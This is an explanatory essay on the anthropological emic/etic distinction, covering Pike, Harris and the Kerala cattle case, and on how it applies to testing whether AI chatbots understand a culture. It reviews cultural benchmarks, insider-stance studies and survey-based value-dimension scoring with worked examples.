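# Emic and etic standards for judging whether an AI system understands a culture

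## What emic and etic mean and why they disagree

Emic and etic are two ways of describing what people in a society do and think. An etic description uses categories that researchers fix in advance so they can apply them to any society and compare the results. An emic description uses the distinctions that members of one society treat as meaningful. The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined the words in 1954, anthropologists argued over them from the 1960s through the 1980s, and psychologists and management scholars still use them. A claim that a chatbot "understands" Ghanaian or Korean culture needs a standard to judge it by, so people who test AI systems now face the same choice of categories.

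Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot in Ghana and runs two tests. In one, it asks the chatbot questions from an international survey and uses the answers to place it on a value dimension, a scale such as individualism to collectivism on which researchers place whole societies by survey answers. The chatbot lands close to Ghana. In the other, people in Kumasi read the chatbot's advice on everyday matters, such as how much to give at the funeral of a colleague's father and who should hand the money over. Most of them reject the advice because following it would give offence.

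The position on the scale is an etic standard, a criterion that researchers set beforehand so they can apply it to many cultures and compare them. The Kumasi readers' judgment supplies an emic standard, a criterion drawn from the distinctions that a culture's own members treat as meaningful. The company's chatbot has passed one standard and failed the other. Which result should count depends partly on what an etic category is, and Pike and his chief opponent, the anthropologist Marvin Harris, never agreed on that.

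### Pike's analogy with speech sounds

Pike studied languages such as those of the Mixtec family at the University of Michigan and for the Summer Institute of Linguistics, a Christian organisation that translates the Bible into lesser-known languages. *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) traces his two words to how linguists do this work. A linguist studying an unknown language starts with phonetics, writing down its sounds in a notation that covers every human language. In that notation, the French word *cher* and the English word *sheep* begin with the same sound.

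Phonemics studies which differences between sounds matter to the speakers of a particular language. To find out, a linguist substitutes one sound for another and checks whether native speakers hear a different word. If the /r/ in *rip* is replaced with /l/, English speakers hear *lip*, so /r/ and /l/ are separate phonemes in English. In Japanese, the same substitution produces no new word, and speakers treat the two sounds as one. The /r/ in *great* also sounds different when a Scot and a Londoner say it, but both are saying the same word. A recording can show that their sounds differ, but only speakers can show that the difference doesn't matter in English.

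Pike formed the words "etic" and "emic" by dropping "phon-" from *phonetic* and *phonemic*, and applied them to all human behaviour. They became "two basic standpoints from which a human observer can describe human behavior". From the etic standpoint, a researcher might draw up formal criteria for statements, orders and promises, then compare how people use them in different places. From the emic standpoint, the researcher studies one culture at a time and tries to discover its own classes instead of applying ready-made ones. Pike's example was two identical statements made in a parliament. One speaker wants to pass a bill and the other wants to block it by prolonging the debate, so the two acts are the same etically but different emically.

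Pike compared the two standpoints to the two pictures in a stereoscope, which show the same object from slightly different angles and give depth when a viewer combines them. But he gave the emic view priority. *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction* (Harris, 1976) quotes against him a passage in which he wrote that a researcher starts with an etic description and refines it until an emic one replaces it, in principle though "probably never in practice". This fits poorly with the comparison, because a stereoscope always needs both pictures. Pike seems to have meant that researchers need both views while they work towards an emic one.

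### Harris and the calves of Trivandrum

Harris took over Pike's words in the 1960s for a different purpose. His theory, cultural materialism, held that the economic, biological and environmental conditions of life determine most of what people do and believe, and that anthropologists should look for general laws connecting the two. He defined the terms by who judges the distinctions a statement uses. An emic statement uses distinctions that the people under study regard as real or appropriate, while an etic statement uses distinctions "judged appropriate by the community of scientific observers". An etic statement may therefore still stand if informants reject it, whereas their rejection counts against an emic one. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Harris listed etic measures that included death rates, calorie and protein intake, the incidence of disease and casualties in war.

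*Emic, etic y ratio de sexos en el ganado vacuno*, a passage from Harris's anthropology textbook in Spanish translation, describes his best-known case, about cattle farmers in the Trivandrum district of Kerala, in southern India. The farmers insisted that all calves had a right to life and that, in keeping with the Hindu prohibition on slaughtering cattle, they would never kill one of their animals or let it starve. Yet male calves died at almost twice the rate of female calves, and among animals under a year old there were 67 males for every 100 females. The farmers knew this and explained that males were weaker and fell ill more often. When Harris asked why, some suggested that the males ate less, and several finally admitted that the males got only a few seconds at the mother's udder.

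Kerala's farmers had little use for male cattle because they needed few draught animals. Harris concluded that they adjusted the sex ratio of their herds to the local economy by slowly starving males, though none of them described it that way or consciously intended it.

The mortality figures alone do not prove this, because male calves might really be frailer, in which case the farmers would have been right. Harris's stronger evidence comes from parts of India with different ecological and economic conditions, where the females died instead and some states had more than 200 adult oxen for every 100 cows. That reversal is what we would expect if survival depended on how useful each sex was to farmers, and inborn male weakness cannot explain it. A later report from Gujarat, Village Square's *The unsuitable boy of India's cattle economy*, fits this pattern. A farmer there who kept only females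 for milk told the reporter that two of every four newborn males "naturally die" within six months, though this is one man's estimate. The anthropologist Davydd Greenwood (1984), in *Cultural Materialism*, made a more general objection to Harris's work on Indian cattle, arguing that it explained fine local adjustments with a description of the environment that covered nearly all of India and was far too coarse for the purpose.

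Outside observers make the opposite mistake just as easily. In a small Brazilian town, Harris noticed children who went to school or to market wearing only one shoe. An observer might reasonably have guessed that they liked going barefoot and thought one shoe was better than two. The children and their parents told him that everyone preferred two shoes, but poor families had brothers and sisters share a pair. Harris concluded that an observer can record what people do without talking to them but cannot learn what they mean by it that way. A tester who sees that a chatbot and a country differ on some scale, and then invents the country's reasons, is making the same kind of guess.

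The two approaches sometimes classify the same facts differently. On the Pacific island of Truk, some married men lived with their father's household, and the anthropologist John Fischer counted them that way. Ward Goodenough, another anthropologist, classified the same arrangement as residence with the mother's brother, even though the mother's brother lived elsewhere. He reasoned that the Trukese traced descent through the mother, so they did not see living "with the father" as one of the choices. Harris called Fischer's count etic and Goodenough's emic. He also cited a later finding that residence on Truk was changing, which made Fischer's version at least as defensible. A standard built from a community's traditional categories can miss a change in what its members do.

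### The argument in Phoenix

In 1988 Pike and Harris met before about six hundred anthropologists at a conference in Phoenix, Arizona, in a session organised by Thomas Headland. The three men published the papers as a book. Headland found that by then scholars were using emic and etic to mean verbal and nonverbal, specific and universal, description and theory, and much else.

Pike's central claim in Phoenix, which he had already made in 1954, was that what scientists call etic is the emic view of their own community. Like everyone else, scientists learn their categories from their language and training, and they may not notice how local those categories are.

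Harris had answered this objection badly in 1976, when he compared it to Bishop Berkeley's philosophy that things exist only in minds and suggested that anyone who held it should retire to contemplate his own brain waves. This missed the point, because one can accept that the calves died and still ask who chose the sex ratio in the first year of life as the thing to measure. He gave a better answer in Phoenix, where he allowed that scientists have an emic view of their own but argued that it is special because they must use it to build a comparative science of all societies. He held that etic analyses "stand or fall" by what they add to general theories that predict new facts or account for past ones. He warned that without that special status, anthropologists would have to give up "all hope of achieving a science of human social life".

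The consequence described in the warning is unwelcome, but it can still be true. Prediction is a more useful standard, and the reversed sex ratios in other parts of India are the kind of result that meets it. Greenwood challenged a weaker point. If material conditions shape everyone's ideas, he asked, what shaped Harris's? Harris had quarrelled with another scholar, Alan Heston, over whether India would be better off with fewer cows. Both men belonged to the community of scientific observers, and Harris's theory didn't explain why one had correct ideas and the other had false ones.

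The anthropologist Mike Salovesh, who had talked at length with both Pike and Harris, thought there was "no way those two were ever going to agree", and he blamed Harris for not understanding what linguists do (*Emic and etic?*, 2000). He was partly right, but the two central claims are less opposed than the men were, because Pike's is about where categories come from and Harris's is about what they can do afterwards. A category may start as the habit of one profession and still predict what happens in places its inventors never visited. Whether it does has to be tested case by case.

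The two positions lead to different next steps for the chatbot in Ghana. In Pike's view, the value dimension belongs to the community of survey researchers. The result is correct in their terms: with these questions, coded in this way, the chatbot's answers fall near the Ghanaian average. But it doesn't show whether the dimension matches any distinction Ghanaians make, so a tester should treat the score as a first transcription and then look for the local contrasts.

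In Harris's view, informants have no veto over an etic statement, so the readers in Kumasi cannot overturn the score by disliking the chatbot. Researchers have to justify the score in another way, for example by showing that it predicts in which countries people will find the chatbot's advice offensive. If it predicts nothing that outsiders can check, "universal" means only that researchers have used the scale in many places. Harris would not have accepted that as enough. He wrote of his "astonishment" that prominent colleagues took etic to mean cross-cultural and emic to mean peculiar to one culture.

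Harris's work is also difficult to use in support of value surveys. He counted opinion polls as emic studies because they deal with what is in people's heads. Psychologists use the terms differently. Lancaster University's *Emic-etic distinction* describes their etic approach as typically taking models and instruments of Western origin and testing them across contrasting cultures. A value dimension is etic in this sense because researchers chose the questions in advance, but that does not give it the authority Harris claimed for etic facts. He claimed that authority for facts such as the deaths of calves, and a survey answer is closer to the farmer's remark that males are weak.

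### Why emic does not mean "said by an insider"

Writers often use "emic" for whatever an insider says and "etic" for whatever an outsider says. Mostowlansky and Rota reject this usage and trace part of it to a 1999 volume on insiders and outsiders in the study of religion. Harris also rejected it, and his 1976 article contains the clearest reasons for doing so.

Insiders often cannot state the distinctions they rely on. The two *p*'s in *paper* are different sounds, since a puff of air follows only the first, but English speakers do not notice the difference. They treat the two as the same sound, which is an emic fact about English. A linguist establishes this by testing which sounds speakers judge to be the same or different, since asking them for a theory of *p* would not help.

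Insiders can also supply etic data. Harris cites the anthropologist Roger Sanjek, who studied social networks. Sanjek got an emic network when he asked people to name those who mattered to them, and an etic one when he encouraged them to recall everyone they had dealt with, important or not. The same people could supply both, because the difference lay in the categories behind the question. The Kerala farmers likewise gave Harris an etic observation when they mentioned the few seconds at the udder.

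In *The Insider/Outsider Debate*, Sutcliffe argues that emic and etic are better research terms than the vague pair insider and outsider because they name methods rather than group membership. Teaching material from the University of Hawaii adds that most outsiders' view of a culture is ethnocentric rather than etic. Like most insiders, they interpret other people by their own customs.

A company that hires Ghanaians to score a chatbot against a checklist from its London office has run an etic test with Ghanaian staff. A foreign researcher who spent months in Kumasi finding out which departures from funeral custom people object to, and which they let pass, could write an emic criterion, though it could be wrong. Harris proposed testing a supposed rule by using it to predict what informants will accept or reject in cases they have not yet judged. If the prediction fails, the researcher has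 misread them. If two rival rules predict equally well, there is no more reason to think people have one in their heads than the other. By the same reasoning, a single respected elder's opinion is evidence for an emic standard, but is not itself one until others are found to judge cases as he does.

### Terms for judging a measure

Headland and colleagues' volume includes a chapter by the cross-cultural psychologist John Berry, whose terms help show where a "universal" test came from. An imposed etic is a measure that researchers make in one culture and apply to another as if it were universal. A derived etic is a shared measure that they build from what separate insider studies of several cultures have in common. Berry also set out research steps for moving from an imposed etic to a derived one.

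Kinship terms show what a derived etic might look like. English has one word for an elder and a younger brother, while many other languages have two. Anthropologists assembled eight distinctions from comparisons of this kind, including generation, sex, relative age and whether a relative is one by blood or by marriage. A given language may lack any one of the eight, but according to the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, together they are enough to define every known system of kinship terms. Goodenough regarded the list as etic and as proof that good emic studies improve the tools for comparison. Harris disagreed because the distinctions came from inside people's heads, and finding them in many cultures did not make them etic. In his words, "Once an eme, always an eme." A derived etic is therefore a contradiction in Harris's strict sense of the term, whereas in the psychologists' sense it is possible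 but hard to make, since somebody must first do the insider studies.

Both emic and etic measures can be judged by their reliability and construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result when only irrelevant things change, such as the day or the order of the questions. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. The farmers of Trivandrum repeatedly told Harris that they treated all calves alike, so a questionnaire on the care of calves would probably have had high reliability there. It would have had almost no construct validity as a measure of how much milk the male calves got, though it might have been valid as a measure of what farmers believed they owed to their animals. A score therefore needs a precise name before anyone can say whether it is valid.

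The last pair of terms, thin and thick description, comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. He imagined two boys who each rapidly contract the right eyelid, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A third boy then parodies the second boy's clumsy wink. A camera would record the same movement all three times. A thin description records only the movement, while a thick description tells the twitch, the wink and the parody apart, so it must include the intention, the audience and the shared code that makes a wink a signal.

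The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description a programme for his discipline in 1973. "Thick" is close in meaning to "emic", but not identical. *Emic and Etic Perspectives* (University of Lucknow, 2020) defines a thick description as one that gives the behaviour, its context and the anthropologist's interpretation, so it includes more than the distinctions that insiders make.

Researchers have since applied the idea to AI-generated images, calling it thick evaluation, which means judging an image by the social meaning that the people it portrays find in it. A thin check of a generated picture of a funeral in Kumasi might count the mourners in red and black cloth, while people from Kumasi might notice that the wrong relatives are wearing red.

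## Deciding what "understands a culture" is to mean, and whose culture

Someone testing whether a chatbot "understands Ghanaian culture" has to decide what "understands" and "Ghanaian culture" mean before choosing between an emic and an etic standard. "Understands" covers several abilities, and a chatbot can have one without the others. Ghanaians include Asante and Ewe, Christians and Muslims, office workers in Accra and cocoa farmers, and they may disagree about what to give at a funeral.

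### Four claims in one word

The European Social Survey asks respondents how strongly they agree that they would feel ashamed if a close family member were gay or lesbian. Suppose most people in a country agree, and many of them use a particular chatbot. A tester asks the chatbot how most people there respond to the statement, and it correctly answers that they agree. When the tester asks whether the chatbot itself agrees, it answers that it strongly disagrees, so it can report the group's view accurately without sharing it.

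The first reply is evidence of cultural knowledge, which is what a model can correctly say about a group's practices, whatever values the model expresses. The second is evidence about cultural alignment, which is how closely a model's expressed values or judgments match those of a stated group. A company might well want a model to score high on cultural knowledge and be content with a low score on cultural alignment.

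Now a nineteen-year-old in that country asks the chatbot how to tell his parents that he is gay. A good reply uses the fact about shame, but also takes into account whether he lives at home and which relative might take his side. Finally, the tester asks for twenty short stories about fathers from that country, and in all twenty the father throws his gay son out. The chatbot correctly reported a majority opinion in the first test, but here it has turned that opinion into a stereotype.

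Researchers have built tests for all four of these abilities and usually label them all as tests of culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 20 benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) by how each one frames culture. "Culture as knowledge" covers tests of facts, traditions and symbols, such as foods and holidays. "Culture as preference" covers tests of shared moral, social or political attitudes, which researchers usually take from surveys or pooled ratings. "Culture as dynamics" covers tests that treat culture as something people do in a particular situation, which varies with the speaker, the audience and the occasion. "Culture as bias" covers tests for stereotypes and for harm to people because of their identity.

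They chose the 20 by hand and do not present them as a representative sample. In their reading, most of the prominent benchmarks test knowledge or preference. They place BLEnD under both knowledge and dynamics. BLEnD consists of questions about everyday life in 16 regions. A correct answer is good evidence that a model has the fact, but much weaker evidence that it would act on the fact sensibly in a conversation.

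### Matching the standard to the claim

For knowledge, the right standard depends on the kind of fact. The share of people who agree with the statement about shame can be judged by an etic standard, because researchers produced that figure with their own question and can check a model's answer against it. Knowledge of what a gift means needs an emic standard. *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clock manufacturer entering Taiwan, where "giving a clock" sounds the same as "sending someone off to their death". Only people in Taiwan can show which clocks, from whom and on what occasion, still give offence.

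Claims about alignment usually call for an etic standard, because a tester who wants to know which of several countries a model is closest to has to ask people in all of them the same questions. However, some of the questions may matter little to the people who answered them. A low score also does not settle whether the model's behaviour fits the culture. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) points out that questionnaires may miss a cultural perspective that a model represents in its ordinary output.

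Whether a reply fits a situation is an emic question, because a fitting reply is one that people there would accept. Judging stereotyping requires both standards. A tester can count how often fathers from two countries throw their sons out in a thousand stories, and the difference is real even if no reader noticed it, much as Harris's mortality figures didn't depend on the farmers' agreement. But to judge whether a given portrait is insulting or just accurate, the tester has to ask the people it portrays.

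### Six faults in existing tests

AlKhamissi and colleagues also describe six recurring faults in the benchmarks and mark which benchmarks have them. "Annotators" here are the people who write or label the test items.

| Fault | Benchmarks marked, of 21 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing on online platforms with mostly Western, urban users | 20 | Social Chemistry 101, a collection of social norms, inherits the biases of Reddit |
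| Treating a country as a culture | 6 | CulturalAtlas states norms in the form "In Chinese culture..." |
| Letting a few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label |
| Reducing moral judgment to scales or yes-or-no answers | 7 | MoralBench relies on a theory that psychologists built from mostly Western samples |
| Assuming that members of a group agree | 6 | Social Chemistry 101 records different reasons but keeps the commonest answer |
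| Removing the context of a situation | 4 | CulturalAtlas reduces customs to trivia |

The counts are rough. The paper gives the number of benchmarks as 20 but lists 21, and one of them, CoCo-LM, is a method for training language models, not a test of culture. NormAd, which covers etiquette in 75 countries, is not marked as treating countries as cultures, although it seems it should be, going by the paper's own description. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a test than as a ranking of the tests it includes.

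How much each fault matters also depends on the claim. Missing context matters little for a question about the date of a holiday, but it makes a question about how to refuse an invitation useless. Material from Reddit is a poor basis for claims about rural India, but a reasonable one for claims about Indians who use Reddit.

### Speaking as an insider

Some researchers also measure whether a model writes as though it belonged to the group it is writing about. Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, had five models write interview scripts in which a reporter talks to a local person in one of ten countries. They made 400 prompts for each country by varying the interviewee's name, age, gender and occupation. A model judge (a language model that scores another model's output) then assessed only whether the interviewer's language in each script suggested that the interviewer was from outside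 the interviewee's culture.

The May 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote as an outsider in 6.5% of its scripts about the United States and 72.5% of those about Papua New Guinea. The other four were small models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They wrote as outsiders in 5% to 21% of the scripts about the United States and 79% to 94% of those about Papua New Guinea. Typical words also differed by country, and included "inclusion" and "individualism" for the United States, "piety" and "lantern" for China, and "tribes" and "ceremonial" for Papua New Guinea.

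Wan and colleagues first suspected that the models knew less about the other countries. In preliminary experiments, they gave ChatGPT the five most relevant documents from Wikipedia or Reddit along with each prompt, but the imbalance did not shrink. Instructions about fair interviewing worked much better by their measure, especially when the model had to criticise and rewrite its own scripts. In the most elaborate version, tested on GPT-4o with 500 prompts, the gap between the United States and the average of the other nine countries fell from 56.3 to 12.5 percentage points. They report this as a 78% reduction in bias.

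The gap narrowed because GPT-4o started writing as an outsider everywhere. Its outsider share rose from 0% to 80.4% for the United States and from 80.9% to 97.8% for Papua New Guinea. That may be the right outcome for a reporter, who should explain Americans as they would anyone else. But "78% less bias" doesn't mean that GPT-4o understands Papua New Guinea better.

The largest study of this kind, *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026), used a system called FRANZ to audit three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Ministral 3 (14 billion). Each model answered 376,350 posts from 57 Reddit forums, with each forum assigned to India, China, the Philippines, the United States, Korea, Russia or Turkey. Model judges labelled the roughly 1.1 million responses for insider or outsider stance, human-like language, sweeping generalisations about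 groups, and conversational qualities such as relevance. All three models usually wrote as outsiders. Ministral took the insider's stance most often and also generalised about groups the most.

Llama 3.1 itself, in the same 8-billion-parameter version, judged whether responses took an insider stance. Two people checked 150 of its labels. One accepted 75% of the "insider" labels and 99% of the "outsider" labels, and the other accepted 100% and 96%. These figures are limited evidence of the judge's accuracy, because the annotators saw each label before deciding whether it was correct, which is easier than labelling a response blind, and every response they checked came from Llama. When Wan and colleagues tried the same model as a judge with their own one-line question, its agreement with two human annotators was −0.16, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The FRANZ prompt added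 a definition and worked examples, which may explain some of the improvement, but the two checks used different measures and texts.

FRANZ also showed a link between insider stance and human-like language. In most of the comparisons that reached significance, responses with an insider's stance were more likely to be labelled "empathetic", "validating" or "emotional", and vice versa. Pawar and colleagues are cautious about the cause, because a sentence such as "I understand how frustrating that is" can count towards both insider stance and human-like language just by being in the first person. The judges for both also ran on the same model and could have made the same mistakes. They call the link "a robust association under a single judge family". Establishing the cause would take a different judge and responses that vary the emotion while keeping the pronouns fixed.

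An insider's tone is not evidence of an insider's knowledge. The FRANZ judge is designed to score a statement's stance, not its truth. If a chatbot writes "in Kumasi we always let the eldest son hand over the money", it can earn the insider label even if no one in Kumasi does that. The experiments on interview scripts suggest the same, since extra documents added information without removing the outsider's tone, and instructions about fairness changed the tone without adding facts about the country.

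Human judges can also mistake a warm reply full of "we" for a culturally well-informed one. A tester can guard against this by rewriting the replies in a neutral third person and having people from the group check the advice in these versions. If the ratings fall when only the "we" and the sympathy are removed, the judges were partly rating the tone.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Most tests define a cultural group by where people live. Wu and colleagues classified 105 text datasets for evaluating cultural alignment and found that 80 identified groups by region and 61 by language, often using both. Only 12 used socioeconomic status and 8 used religion.

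There are good reasons to use countries to stand for cultures, since people in one country usually share laws, schools and news media, and national surveys supply figures to compare a model with. Wan and colleagues, who use ten countries, defend the practice by citing the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and the sociologist Wayne Baker, who wrote in 2000 that the nation "remains a key unit of shared experience". Wan and colleagues also point out that other AI researchers use countries, which makes results easier to compare but does not show that the practice is sound.

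AlKhamissi and colleagues cite the anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson, who argued that nation-states are political constructions shaped by colonisation and movement across borders, not natural cultural units. A national label hides ethnic, religious and linguistic differences within the country and leaves out people who have moved away. Using a language instead can be worse. The LLM-GLOBE benchmark, for example, treats Arabic as the marker of a single "Middle Eastern culture". AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the national category as one layer alongside local, diasporic and transnational ones.

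Even a country's name in a forum's title can be misleading. The FRANZ audit lists a forum called IndianCountry under India, but ICT News describes Reddit's "Indian Country" as a group that brings together Native people from reservations and cities. The American list includes CopaAmerica, named after South America's football championship, and the Chinese list includes a forum for Chinese laser cutters. These forums may supply few of the posts, but they passed a manual check. Pawar and colleagues themselves say their results describe Reddit communities, not cultures.

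How much a country matters is partly an empirical question. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024, in 29 European countries and Israel. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Each model answered the survey's questions on values and opinions 20 times in English, and the researchers took its most frequent answer to each. They scored a person's closeness to a model on one question as

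$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_p - a_m|}{R}$$

where $a_p$ is the person's answer, $a_m$ the model's answer and $R$ the number of options. If a person chooses 1 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, the score is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. Averaging over the questions that all the models answered gives one score for each pair of person and model.

The average across all respondents ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest averages, and both tended to choose the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never very far from anyone's, so a model can score closer to respondents by avoiding a position.

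Country made a clear difference. Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest away, with a gap of 0.09 between them. The widest gap within any of the 15 social characteristics was 0.05, between Muslims and Protestants. The differences between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country roughly the same social mix. So although people with more money and education were also closer to the models, Sweden probably didn't come first just because its population has more of both.

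They then tried to predict each person's score. Country alone explained from 7.3% of the variation (for Mistral Large) to 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6). For every model, this was at least about as much as all 15 social characteristics explained together. Country and social characteristics combined explained more than either alone, from 27.8% to 42.8%. But on a subset of 21 questions about broad personal values, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set, which includes questions on climate change and European unification, may partly reflect a country's political climate and media.

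Scholars who study human values disagree along similar lines. In Wightman and colleagues' summary, Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz found that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues defend nations as powerful cultural units. The new figures can't settle the dispute, because they measure how far people are from a model, not from one another. Two neighbours with opposite opinions can be equally far from a model that answers in the middle. The figures do support keeping country in the analysis, but not as the only factor, since even the best prediction left more than half of the variation unexplained.

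A tester should choose the group to fit the claim. A country is a sensible group for a claim about national law, school customs or the answers to a national survey. It is too broad for advice on funerals in Kumasi, and "Asante" may still be too broad if Christian and Muslim families there follow different customs.

### A form to fill in before testing

Wu and colleagues propose that anyone evaluating alignment specify the group, the elements of its culture, such as food or kinship, and the "awareness scope". The scope is either the majority's pattern or the variety within the group. Their example is a tour guide asked about alcohol in Saudi Arabia. One answer gives the general prohibition and suggests other drinks. The other adds that non-Muslim diplomats can use licensed premises in Riyadh and that the rules may change for tourists. By their count, 97.1% of the datasets test only for the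 majority's pattern.

Which answer is better depends on who is asking and why, so the form also needs a line for the setting. In *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025) define cultural awareness as requiring a model to recognise the social context of a task before interpreting anything in it. They note that judgments of hate speech vary with local norms, unlike mathematical reasoning. Their definition also includes alignment, so a score for "cultural awareness" does not by itself show which claim the test supports.

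The last line of the form states the decision that depends on the result, and is best filled in first. A team only choosing between two models can accept a roughly defined group and a few wrong items, as long as the errors do not favour one of the models. A team whose chatbot will advise mourners needs a carefully defined group and correct items.

| Line | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Knowledge, alignment, fitting behaviour or absence of stereotypes; the subjects it covers; whether the majority's custom is enough | The chatbot gives advice on funeral gifts that people can follow without causing offence, including where families differ |
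| Group | Whose judgments count, and whom the claim leaves out | Asante adults in Kumasi who have recently given money at a funeral; no claim about other Ghanaians |
| Setting | Who asks, in which language and for what purpose | Younger office workers who ask in English or Twi before the funeral of a colleague's father |
| Decision | What happens after a pass or a fail, and what a wrong result would cost | Pass: offer funeral advice in Kumasi only. Fail: tell users to ask an older relative. A false pass could embarrass a user in front of a grieving family |

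## Placing a model on universal value dimensions

Value surveys suit claims about whole countries, such as the claim that a chatbot's values are closer to those of Ghanaians than to those of Americans, but they cannot test a chatbot's advice on funeral gifts in Kumasi. To test a claim about countries, researchers give the model a survey that people in many countries have already answered. They average the model's answers, convert the averages into scores on a few value dimensions, and measure how far these scores are from each country's. The questions and scoring are the same for every country, so this is an etic standard in the psychologists' sense.

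### Choosing a survey and asking its questions

Three bodies of survey research are the usual candidates for universal value dimensions. The Dutch scholar Geert Hofstede described the people behind each in a 2013 note, *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*.

| Survey research | Who answered | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Adults from the general population in more than 100 societies | Hundreds of attitudes, ten of which make up the Inglehart–Welzel map |
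| Hofstede's | For his 1980 book, employees of one company, IBM, in 40 countries | Six dimensions, such as power distance |
| Shalom Schwartz's | For a 1994 study, school teachers and university students from 38 nations | Basic values and their conflicts |

Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement and self-direction, in a circle. People who rank one value highly tend to rank its neighbours highly too, while values on opposite sides, such as tradition and stimulation, conflict. Schwartz compares nations on a separate set of dimensions, such as hierarchy versus egalitarianism. Wightman and colleagues separately analysed 21 questions on personal values that come from his work. Most of the studies below use the other two sources.

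The tester then decides whether the model should answer as itself or in a role. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, told each model that it was an average person from a named country and asked how important it was, in an ideal job, to have a boss it could respect. A typical reply was "2 - very important". Answers given in a role are closer to cultural knowledge, because the model is estimating what other people value. Only answers given without a country in the prompt reveal much about the values a model expresses by default.

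Models often decline to give opinions, so testers add an instruction to choose an option. They also repeat each question, because wording and chance both affect the reply. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) used ten versions of the instructions and repeated each ten times, for 100 answers per question.

Averaging these answers loses information. If half a country chooses 1 on a five-point scale and half chooses 5, the country has the same average as a model that always chooses 3. Partly for this reason, Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* for comparing whole distributions of answers. The two best-known sets of dimensions both start from averages.

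### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced ten items from the World Values Survey to two dimensions and mapped countries on them. Eight items are about happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, respect for authority, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified. The other two are short indices. One measures whether people put order and stable prices ahead of free speech and a say in government, and the other measures whether they want children to learn independence or obedience.

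The items have different scales, so researchers first standardise each country's average by subtracting the mean of all the countries and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose countries average 7 out of 10 on the importance of God, with a standard deviation of 2. A country or model that averages 3 then scores −2 on that item.

Many of the items also go together. Countries where people attach great importance to God tend to be countries where they reject abortion and are proud of their nationality. Principal component analysis uses such patterns to replace the ten standardised scores with two weighted sums, called PC1 and PC2, that keep as much as possible of the difference between countries. Researchers then usually rotate the components so that each item counts mainly towards one of them. The last step converts the components into positions on the published map:

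$$x = 1.81 \cdot PC_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61 \cdot PC_2 - 0.01$$

The horizontal axis runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and political participation. The vertical axis runs from "traditional" values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, to "secular-rational" ones.

Suppose a model's answers give PC1 = 1.5 and PC2 = 0.3. Its position is then x = 1.81 × 1.5 + 0.38, or about 3.10, and y = 1.61 × 0.3 − 0.01, or about 0.47. An imaginary country with components of 0.2 and −0.5 would be at about (0.74, −0.82). The horizontal gap is 2.35 and the vertical gap is 1.29, so by Pythagoras's theorem the model is 2.68 units from the country.

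The added constants, 0.38 and −0.01, don't affect this distance because they are added to both the model's and the country's scores and cancel out. The multipliers give a gap in PC1 slightly more weight than an equal gap in PC2. A distance of 2.68 is hard to interpret until the tester compares it with something familiar, such as the distance between two countries.

Yan Tao and colleagues applied the map to language models in *Auditing and Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2023). According to Sukiennik and colleagues, Tao's team compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 with 107 countries and found all three close to Western Europe. Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country reduced the bias. The results are limited to how OpenAI's early models answered English prompts, since the study tested no other companies' models or other languages.

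### Hofstede's questionnaire and its free constant

Hofstede's six dimensions are power distance, individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Testers usually measure them with the 2013 edition of his Values Survey Module, which has four questions for each dimension and six more about the respondent. Power distance is the extent to which the less powerful members of a society expect and accept that power is unequal. Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, give its formula as

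$$PDI = 35(m_{07} - m_{02}) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C$$

where each $m$ is a sample's average answer to the question with that number, from 1 to 5. Question 7 concerns how important it is that a boss consults you, and question 2 how important it is to have a boss you can respect. On both, 1 means "of utmost importance", so people who care little about being consulted raise the score. Question 20 is about how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, and question 23 about whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, took their item weights from the questionnaire's manual, and those weights and signs match this formula.

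$C$ is a constant that researchers may choose, for example to bring their scores into the range from 0 to 100. Suppose teachers in one country average 2.4, 1.9, 3.1 and 2.7 on questions 7, 2, 20 and 23. Their score is 35 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.4 + $C$, which is 27.5 + $C$. If teachers in another country score −1.5 + $C$, the gap between them is 29 whatever $C$ is. But the first group's score is 27.5 if the researcher sets $C$ to 0 and 77.5 if the researcher sets it to 50.

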